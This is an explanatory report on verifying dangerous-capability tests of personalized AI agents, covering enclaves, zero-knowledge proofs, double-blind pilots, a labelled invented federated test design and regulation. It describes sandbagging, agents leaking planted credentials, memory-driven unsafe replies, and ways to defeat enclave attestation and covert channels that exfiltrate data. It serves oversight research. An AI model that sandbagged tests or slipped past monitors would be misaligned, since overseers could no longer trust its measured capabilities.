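Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave that could use only CPUs. To save memory, they compressed each weight to about 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (article summarization) and ToxicChat (user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic answers).

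| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The rest of the difference comes from the lack of a graphics processor.

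If the assistant wrote 25,000 tokens in each of the twenty intrusion exercises, running them all in this enclave would take one instance about 75 hours and cost about $29. The graphics processor would finish in 41 minutes for 60 cents.

The model on the graphics processor was uncompressed, which probably explains part of its higher MMLU score. Schnabl and colleagues' system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, and they suggest that auditing the compressed model is a valid approximation of auditing the original. This is risky when testing for dangerous capabilities, because compression might make a model fail tests that the version in use would pass.

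Enclaves that include graphics processors have since removed most of this overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Turning on the hardware's protection made the model only 6.7% slower when it ran across eight graphics processors. When the testers also recorded the model's internal activations, the slowdown rose to 33.4%, because the protection encrypts traffic between the ordinary and graphics processors and the recording tool makes them exchange many more small messages. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used.

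### Pilots with secret tests and secret weights

An auditor who tests a model through its public interface has to send the developer every question. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. A researcher wrote the evaluation using fake versions of both. Anthropic and the institute reviewed and signed the code, and an enclave then ran it on the stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, and moving files and computing took only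 71 seconds of that. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real confidential weights and prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own unreleased prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses to them.

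In *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), both sides had to approve all the code, although some of it was secret. The paper describes a compromise in which each side can black out parts of its code if the enclave restricts those parts to a list of basic operations, such as adding two arrays, that can't send data over a network. Whoever rents the enclave has one extra power, which is to switch it off. An assessor should therefore ask how many runs ended early, in case the developer stopped the ones it expected to go badly.

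Trask and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot, the cloud provider was Google, the company the prompts had to be hidden from, so the prompts' secrecy depended heavily on the chip makers.

The pilots protected two secrets, the model and the test. Testing the network engineer's assistant would mean protecting a third, her notes, which belong to neither the developer nor the evaluator. She or someone acting for her would also have to approve the code.

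### Known weaknesses of enclaves

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that measures how much side channels, such as a program's pattern of memory use, reveal on AMD servers. The toolkit tracks memory use in blocks of 4 kilobytes, or 64 bytes when it watches the processor's cache. The researchers tried it on three kinds of privacy software and found new leaks, including one in a Google program that finds common entries in data from many people's devices. That program's behavior depended on the data, so someone watching it could learn what a person had contributed.

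The most serious leak for capability testing requires the attacker's own code inside the enclave, deliberately using memory in a pattern that the machine's owner can read from outside. Zhang and colleagues sent out data this way at 497 kilobits per second, enough to copy a megabyte of the engineer's notes in about 16 seconds. An operator that wrote the test program and ran the server could do this while the official report contained only a score from 0 to 20. The double-blind pilot's list of basic operations probably wouldn't prevent it, because the channel needs only ordinary memory reads.

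Secret test prompts can leak too. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host could infer users' prompts to a Llama model from the model's memory accesses as it split the text into tokens and looked them up. The model ran on Intel TDX, which the double-blind pilot also used.

Zhang and colleagues report that Intel, AMD and Arm do not claim their enclaves prevent leaks through memory pages and caches, and expect software developers to deal with these leaks. AMD plans fixes for two other leaks on its Zen 5 processors, one through changes in encrypted memory and one through performance counters. The maintainers of the three affected open-source projects acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection.

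When an assistant looks up a note, the host may learn which note it used. Software defenses against this can add a lot of overhead. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, prevented the leak by having the model read every record in a fixed order. This added 233% overhead compared with ordinary retrieval for 10 records and 2,567% for 80. Someone with thousands of notes would need a method with less overhead.

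An attacker may also be able to forge the signature. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains that AMD's attestation key derives from secrets stored in each chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the key's root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. Someone with that seed could probably sign a report for a test that never ran in an enclave. Assessors can normally reject reports from outdated firmware, but this might not help if an attacker can derive keys for newer versions from the same seed.

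Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit in enclaves on several vendors' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because breaking any one enclave exposes them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't depend on a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs for model evaluations. Their software translates a model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. For test questions *x*ᵢ and published answers *y*ᵢ, the owner proves that it knows weights *W* such that

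$$H(W)=h\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_i,W)=y_i\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where *f* is the model's calculation and *h* is a published fingerprint. Anyone can then check the proofs and work out the accuracy from the answers. If the owner wants to hide the answers as well, a further proof can show only the accuracy.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
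|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Image decoder | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

The language model took about twenty times as long as the larger image decoder because proving time depends on how many operations a model performs as well as how many parameters it has. It also needed a 219-gigabyte file to make its proofs. Each token needs its own proof, so a 500-token answer would take 16 days on one machine, though several machines could prove different tokens in parallel.

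These times come from a tool designed to work with any kind of model. South and colleagues note that other researchers had already proved outputs of specific large language models, using code written for graphics processors. Cryptography is now manageable for simple models, such as ZKP-FedEval's small image classifier, but it is still slow for large ones. Duddu and He say that private inference with cryptographic methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, takes hundreds of seconds per token.

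South and colleagues suggest answering users immediately and proving only some of the answers later. A user could challenge answers at random, and the provider would have to prove that the audited model can produce them. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of answers, and those answers always differed from the audited model's, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. But if both models would answer "B" to a multiple-choice question, the provider could use the cheaper model and still pass a challenge to that answer.

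Agents are even harder to evaluate with cryptographic proofs. South and colleagues point out that when a test scores code by running it, a proof that hid the code would also have to show that the code ran correctly. In an intrusion exercise, the assistant might send a hundred commands to a simulated network, and a complete proof would have to include the network's replies.

### Binding a result to one person's assistant

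If the engineer's assistant uses the released weights, *H*(*M*) is the same for her copy as for everyone else's, and a signed score doesn't show whether the test included her notes. Schnabl and colleagues' live service excludes such notes because it starts every session in a new enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage, to prevent one user's prompts from leaking to another. An operator that adopted this rule for a capability test would again measure the released model without her notes.

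The signature for a personalized assistant has to cover more:

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(\text{software}),\,H(M),\,H(A),\,H(S),\,H(T),\,R,\,n\big).$$

Here *A* is the adapter, if there is one, and *S* is the rest of the adapted state, including notes, procedures, documents, tools and permissions. The assessor chooses a random number *n* for each test, so the operator can't reuse an old signature.

Duddu and He's system already signs most of these parts, although they built it to answer questions about several parties' private documents, not to test safety. It fingerprints the model together with its adapter, fingerprints each private input separately, and signs a statement linking these fingerprints to the output. The system fingerprints the model once, at startup, which took about a minute for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one application, fingerprinting and signing added only 6 to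 11 milliseconds per party.

One hardware signature can also cover many users. The enclave combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left, which it signs. With 100,000 users, each would need 17 other fingerprints to check that the signature covers theirs. Duddu and He tested batches of up to six parties.

The simplest option is to fingerprint the notes when the test runs. If a dispute arises, the engineer or the operator can produce a saved copy, and anyone allowed to see it can check that it matches. The fingerprint should include a secret random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short note, such as a medical preference, and confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint. But a fingerprint only identifies the data that entered the test, so the signature would still be valid if the operator had left out the firewall procedure.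 The fingerprint also can't help the assessor judge later changes to the notes. Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, so the assessor can't tell a corrected spelling from a new attack method.

*A fresh snapshot.* The assessor could instead send *n* without warning and require a test of the current notes. The random number proves that the signature is new, but the notes could still come from last month's backup. To rule this out, the software that stores the notes would also have to run in an enclave, number every version and sign the latest number. The storage would also need protection against someone resetting the whole machine to an earlier state. Even then, the attestation may not cover everything the assistant uses. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of enclaves for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out that document search, external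 storage and tools often sit partly or wholly outside the attested part of the system. They found no established framework that protects a whole agent.

*A check on the live service.* The strongest option is to show that the assistant answering the engineer today has the same state as the one that took the test. Schnabl and colleagues' live enclave shuts down if the model has changed. Applied to memory, that rule would disable the assistant the first time it saved a note. The storage software could instead keep a chain of fingerprints. If *c*ₜ is the latest change, the new fingerprint is

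$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},\,c_t).$$

This chain would show that today's state came from the tested one through, say, twelve recorded changes, but not how the assistant would score now, since one of those changes might have added the firewall procedure. The assessor could require a new test after a certain number of changes, or immediately after the assistant gained a new adapter, tool, permission or written procedure. Under the second rule, an assistant that writes a procedure after every job would need testing almost every day.

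All three options also create a privacy problem. If every answer carried a signed fingerprint, anyone who saw the same fingerprint on two answers could conclude that both came from the same user. The signing key can also identify someone. AMD's attestation keys are unique to each chip, which reveals little when thousands of people share a server, but a laptop that signed its score with such a key would in effect identify the engineer. To avoid this, the laptop could send the signature to an enclave that checked it, discarded it and added the score to a total. The assessor would then have to trust the enclave's own signature, because the evidence for each score would be gone.

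## A worked design for testing 200,000 personal agents

No one appears to have published a federated test of a dangerous capability in people's own personalized agents. Google and Apple have tested personalization for typing, speech and news on real users' devices, while safety researchers have tested agents with memory on invented users. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes an audit in which a crawler chats with commercial agents through the accounts of made-up personas. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives agents constructed memories, then has a simulated user praise shortcuts and criticize safe answers that have drawbacks. *MemAudit* (2026), which also relies on synthetic users, warns that they may not represent multilingual or highly privacy-protective people, among others.

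The closest model for a capability test is an experiment in *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents become less safe as they accumulate ordinary memories. When an email agent processed 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, unsafe replies built up over time. But they also built up for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

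To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved a read-only snapshot of an agent's memory after every 200 interactions. They gave the model the same 40 requests with each snapshot and with no memory. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the model replied safely without memory and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate of such replies reached 30–50% for memory systems that search widely through old material. It often stayed at 10–20% for a system that favors recent material. These rates apply only to the chosen requests, so they don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

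### The test, step by step

The following design and its results are invented. The design reuses the snapshots and the paired runs. An operator has 200,000 personal agents, including the network engineer's, and tests them every quarter for skill at breaking into computer networks. An agent exceeds the threshold if it solves at least 15 of the 20 intrusion exercises.

1. *Copy the state.* The test software copies the agent's notes, procedures, documents and permissions into a sandbox, and records a fingerprint of the copy.
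2. *Block writes and real actions.* As in the test of the bank's assistant, the agent can't change its real memory, and it works with a simulated network, email and payments. Fake passwords replace the owner's.
3. *Run both versions.* The agent attempts the exercises once with the copied state and once without it, in random order and otherwise under the same conditions.
4. *Score the runs.* A program checks whether each run recovered a hidden password. If either version solves 15 or more, it repeats the test on new variants of the exercises, and the lower of its two scores counts.
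5. *Clip the report.* The software reduces everything to one mark in one of six boxes. The first is for agents with no valid score, because of a crash or repeated refusals. Three are for scores of 0–4, 5–9 and 10–14 with memory. The fifth is for agents that reach 15 with memory, and the last is for agents that reach 15 only without it. Each person counts once, even with agents on several devices, because three marks from one person would triple that person's epsilon.
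6. *Add central noise.* An enclave adds up the marks and adds Laplace noise to each total. The operator has promised each user an epsilon of 1 for the year, so each quarter gets 0.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.7.
7. *Release the totals.* The operator publishes the six noisy numbers and deletes the sandboxes. The fifth number is the threshold count, and the others complete the histogram.

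The fake passwords can also test the sandbox. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique strings as credentials and searched for them in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. This catches an agent that leaves a password out of its answer but writes it to a file. In this design, a planted string found outside the sandbox would show that step 2 had failed.

The repeat in step 4 is necessary because luck could easily produce more high scores than dangerous agents do. Suppose the released model solves nine exercises on average, with a 45% chance of solving each one. If 120,000 agents had no useful memory at all, about 770 would still solve 15 or more in a single run, but only about five would do so in both runs. The repeat doesn't remove all the luck. If memory had raised 10,000 agents to an average of eleven exercises, about 31 would pass twice, although their typical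 score is well below the threshold.

The sixth box is a direct check on whether luck explains the result. If memory made no difference, about as many agents would reach 15 only with memory as only without it. If the last two totals are 60 only with memory and 5 only without it, memory probably explains most of the 60. The privacy noise matters little here, since a published count of 60 means the true count is probably between 48 and 72.

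### Running costs

If each of the forty runs takes 25,000 tokens, testing one agent takes a million tokens. A laptop that generates 20 tokens per second would need about 14 hours, or roughly two nights of charging. A phone at 5 tokens per second would need 56 hours, and many owners would unplug it before it finished.

Many assistants store memory on the device but run the model in a data center, in which case the operator pays for the testing. At the price Schnabl and colleagues give for an 8-billion-parameter model on a graphics processor, testing one agent would cost $1.20, and all 200,000 would cost $240,000 per quarter. A frontier model would cost much more.

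The software could save time by stopping a run after six failures, since the agent can no longer reach 15 passes. An agent with a 45% chance of passing each exercise would stop after about eleven exercises on average. The threshold count would stay the same, but the histogram would lose its lower ranges, and running times would again partly reveal each agent's score.

### Hazardous questions on users' machines

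Sending the exercises to 200,000 machines also gives them to the machines' owners. If one owner in 10,000 copied them, there would be about 20 leaks every quarter. People could then post solutions, and an agent might retrieve one in the next test instead of solving the exercise itself.

Some questions are dangerous even without their answers. A biology question that identifies the hardest step in making a pathogen would help someone who didn't know which step to work on. The answers are also dangerous, because an agent that exceeds the threshold will have written working attack scripts on its owner's computer. The software should delete the scripts, but an owner with full control of the machine could save them first.

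*Proxy tasks* require the same skill in a harmless setting. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists proxy tests for classified material among its examples of evaluation methods. A proxy task for intrusion might use an invented company's network.

But proxies work less well for personalized agents than for a released model. If the invented company has an invented firewall, the engineer's agent may never look up her firewall procedure, and the test will miss the memory that matters. The simulated network should therefore contain copies of common real products, with flaws that their makers have already fixed. An equivalent is harder to find in biology, where a task similar enough to trigger the relevant memory may itself be dangerous.

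Enclaves in a data center can hide the real questions from owners, but only for agents whose memory is already there or whose owners agree to upload it. An enclave inside a phone gives weaker protection because the owner has physical access to the phone. Google designed AISeal, for example, to protect the owner's data from attackers, not to protect a test from the owner.

The operator could combine the two approaches by sending proxy tasks to every device and running the sensitive exercises in server enclaves for a few thousand volunteers. Comparing the volunteers' results on both tests would show how well the proxy tasks predict results on the sensitive exercises, at least for people like them.

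### The 80,000 agents without a score

Suppose 120,000 agents return a valid score and 60 of them exceed the threshold. The share among those reporting is 60/120,000, or 0.05%. Nothing in the data says how the other 80,000 would have scored. If *n* is the number of agents, *m* the number with valid scores and *x* the number of those over the threshold, the true share must satisfy

$$\frac{x}{n}\;\le\;\text{true share}\;\le\;\frac{x+(n-m)}{n}.$$

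If none of the missing agents is over the threshold, the share over it is 60/200,000, or 0.03%, which is the lower limit. If all of them are, the share is 80,060/200,000, or 40.03%, which is the upper limit. The gap between the limits equals the share of agents that are missing, here 40 percentage points, however many agents the operator has. Privacy noise moves either limit by only about 0.006 percentage points.

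Almost nobody would believe the upper limit, but a narrower range needs an assumption about the missing agents:

| Assumed rate among the missing 80,000 | Missing agents over the threshold | Share of all 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.03% |
| Same as the agents that reported | 40 | 0.05% |
| Ten times as high | 400 | 0.23% |
| A hundred times as high | 4,000 | 2.03% |
| All of them | 80,000 | 40.03% |

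An operator that reports 0.05% for the whole population has chosen the second row without saying so. That choice is hard to defend for intrusion skills, because the owners of the most capable agents may be the most likely to opt out.

The operator may be able to rule out some of the missing agents without reading any user's memory. An agent with an empty memory, no adapter and no extra tools is the same as the released model, which the operator can test in its own laboratory. If the operator finds from storage records that 50,000 of the missing agents are like this, only 30,000 remain unknown, and the upper limit falls to 15.03%.

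A follow-up sample would help more. The operator could pick 1,000 of the 80,000 at random and try much harder to test them, for example by paying the owners or offering to run the exercises in a server enclave. If 900 finish and none exceeds the threshold, the rate among agents whose owners can be persuaded is probably below 0.33%. The upper limit for the whole population would then be roughly 4%. Nearly all of that comes from the 100 owners who still don't take part, so money is better spent persuading them than enlarging the sample.

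### Seven claims behind a low count

An assessor who concludes from a low count that few agents are dangerous has to accept seven claims. They are ordered so that each one matters little if an earlier one is false. For example, even an accurate total doesn't measure danger if the test is invalid.

1. *The test is valid.* Solving 15 exercises has to indicate an ability to break into real networks. Experts can check this in a laboratory by giving the same agents both the exercises and realistic attacks on practice networks. The assessor has to trust that the relationship also holds for users' agents, some of which will be unlike any in the laboratory.

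2. *The software tested the right instance.* A fingerprint can't show that the software copied all the notes. For better evidence, the assessor could open 100 undercover accounts, as in *FORGETMENOT*, and teach each agent a procedure known to lift it well over the threshold. If all 100 reported and the published count was still only 60, the test must have missed some of them. The operator must not know which accounts they are. Even if the test finds all 100, the assessor has to trust that it also copies the more complicated memories of real users.

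3. *The agent made a full effort.* An agent may refuse an exercise, or recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The EU chapter asks evaluators to minimize this risk and to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. In a laboratory they can fine-tune the model or use a version with most of its safeguards removed. Sending that version to 200,000 laptops would create the danger that the test is looking for. The undercover accounts provide some evidence of effort, but the assessor has to trust that a skilled owner couldn't get much more out of an agent than the test did.

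4. *The software ran honestly.* In an enclave, attestation is evidence for this, but the assessor has to trust the chip maker. On an ordinary laptop, the owner can change the program or invent a score, so there the assessor has to trust the owners.

5. *The agents that reported resemble the others.* Response rates by device, memory size and country are evidence, and so is a follow-up sample. Whatever these leave unexplained is an assumption, and the operator should publish the worst-case limits beside it.

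6. *The total is correct.* Cryptographic checks can show that every report has a valid form, and an enclave's signature can show that the right program added them up. Neither rules out invented agents or missing heavy users, so the assessor has to trust the operator not to tamper with the list.

7. *The result is still current.* A signature can cover the date and the model version, and a series of quarterly counts shows how fast the population is changing. But Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that unsafe behavior typically increased as memory grew, mainly because of how much the agents had stored and less because of the order in which they stored it. Between tests, the assessor has to trust that nothing important has changed.

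An assessor who was 90% sure of each claim, and treated the claims as independent, would be only 48% sure of all seven.

A high count needs less support than a low one. If the count is 60, low effort or missing agents can only mean that the true number is higher. The assessor mainly has to rule out an invalid test, luck, false reports and a faulty total. The operator can therefore have good reason to act on a high count even if the test was too weak for a low count to be reassuring.

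### Acting on an anonymous alarm

Even if the assessor believes the count of 60, neither the assessor nor the operator knows which agents these are, and the operator can't add a way to identify them afterwards without breaking its promise to all 200,000 users. If users expected the operator to do that, more of those with dangerous agents would opt out of the next test.

A *local gate*, like the one Wang and colleagues proposed for Google's keyboard, could still act on each device's own result. It might stop an agent that exceeded the threshold from using certain procedures, or require its owner to confirm risky steps. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that could be part of such a gate. Before an agent replies, the monitor examines the notes the agent has retrieved and predicts whether they will lead to a violation. If so, the agent can drop those notes, answer without memory or send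 the request for checking. The monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical simulation and 98% in the registrar simulation, but judging by its other scores, about half of its warnings were false. Because it looks for problems such as leaks of private information, a version for intrusion would need its own training and testing.

A gate can also check actions. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma et al., 2026) describes SealCall, which lets an outside safety company help judge an agent's next step without seeing it. Software under the user's control turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The company's server compares this list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted similarity scores. Only the user's software can decrypt the scores, and it blocks the action if the highest one is above a limit.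 On 1,252 proposed actions from public records of agents at work, SealCall's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. One encrypted comparison took about 0.18 seconds. The company could add new examples after an alarm, and every device could start using them without revealing anything about its owner.

SealCall assumes that the user's software is trustworthy. This makes sense if the aim is to protect users from their own agents' mistakes, but a user who wants to break into networks could remove SealCall. Checking memories one at a time can also miss harm. Chen and colleagues cite EvoBreak, in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together.

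Most of the 60 owners may also have legitimate reasons for what their agents can do. The engineer tests her clients' firewalls as part of her job, and a gate that blocked her procedure would make her agent much less useful. If her agent runs on the operator's servers, a sudden string of blocked requests might reveal that hers was one of the 60.

*Notices to users* interfere less. The engineer's laptop could show her a private notice that her agent has saved procedures that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and suggest that she encrypt or delete them. It could also ask her to let the operator examine them. If a third of the 60 owners agreed, the operator would have 20 real cases to study. But a malicious owner would learn from the same notice that the agent is unusually good at intrusion. Sending general advice to all 200,000 users would avoid that, though most would probably ignore it.

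The operator can also *change the shared model or application*. It might stop agents from saving working attack code, train the model to refuse more intrusion requests, or limit how far back agents search their memories. The last idea has some support from experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, in which the memory system that favored recent material got only slightly worse as its history grew. Any of these changes would also affect the other 199,940 users, most of whom would lose something useful and gain little.

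The next quarterly test would show roughly whether the change had worked. The difference between two published counts has a noise standard deviation of 8, so a fall from 60 to 20 would be clear, but a fall from 60 to 50 could easily be noise. The operator should decide before the first test which count will trigger which response, because it will be tempted to explain away an embarrassing count after seeing it.

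### What current rules ask of outside assessors

The EU's code is voluntary, but it gives providers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the Act's obligations for these models. The chapter covers models and excludes AI systems as such, but it says that risk assessments should consider the software around a model where that software is reasonably foreseeable.

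Providers must keep monitoring a model after release, including as part of any assistant they run themselves. The chapter's examples of monitoring methods include privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. A federated capability test would fit that description, but neither the monitoring rules nor the appendix on evaluations requires tests of individual users' copies. A provider could follow both without testing an agent that holds a year of someone's notes.

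The quarterly design would easily meet some of the chapter's requirements. Providers generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so each update could include two rounds of results. Providers also need permission to store or analyze the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests, which would help an assessor keep the exercises secret.

Other requirements conflict with the design. Reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more. In a federated test, these samples would contain users' notes. The operator could supply samples from the undercover accounts and from volunteers instead, but these would not be a random sample of the agents tested. Evaluation teams must also have the resources to inspect results for software bugs and refusals that make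 a model look less capable than it is, but in the quarterly design they would see only how many agents had no valid score.

The chapter would also require the provider to update its report if an alarm at a count of 60 seriously undermined its reasons for calling a risk acceptable. If the provider found the risk unacceptable, it would have to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. It could do any of these without knowing who the 60 users were.

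American commitments are newer and much less detailed. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to have an independent external auditor assess whether its internal controls are working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Those controls should "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, but the signers announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

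In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

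An auditor who only assesses whether controls work could approve a company that tests each released model carefully but never tests a personalized one. Monitoring model safety sounds broader, but the published commitments don't say what evidence an auditor must see. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so a company could hire its auditor before it decides what the auditor will check.
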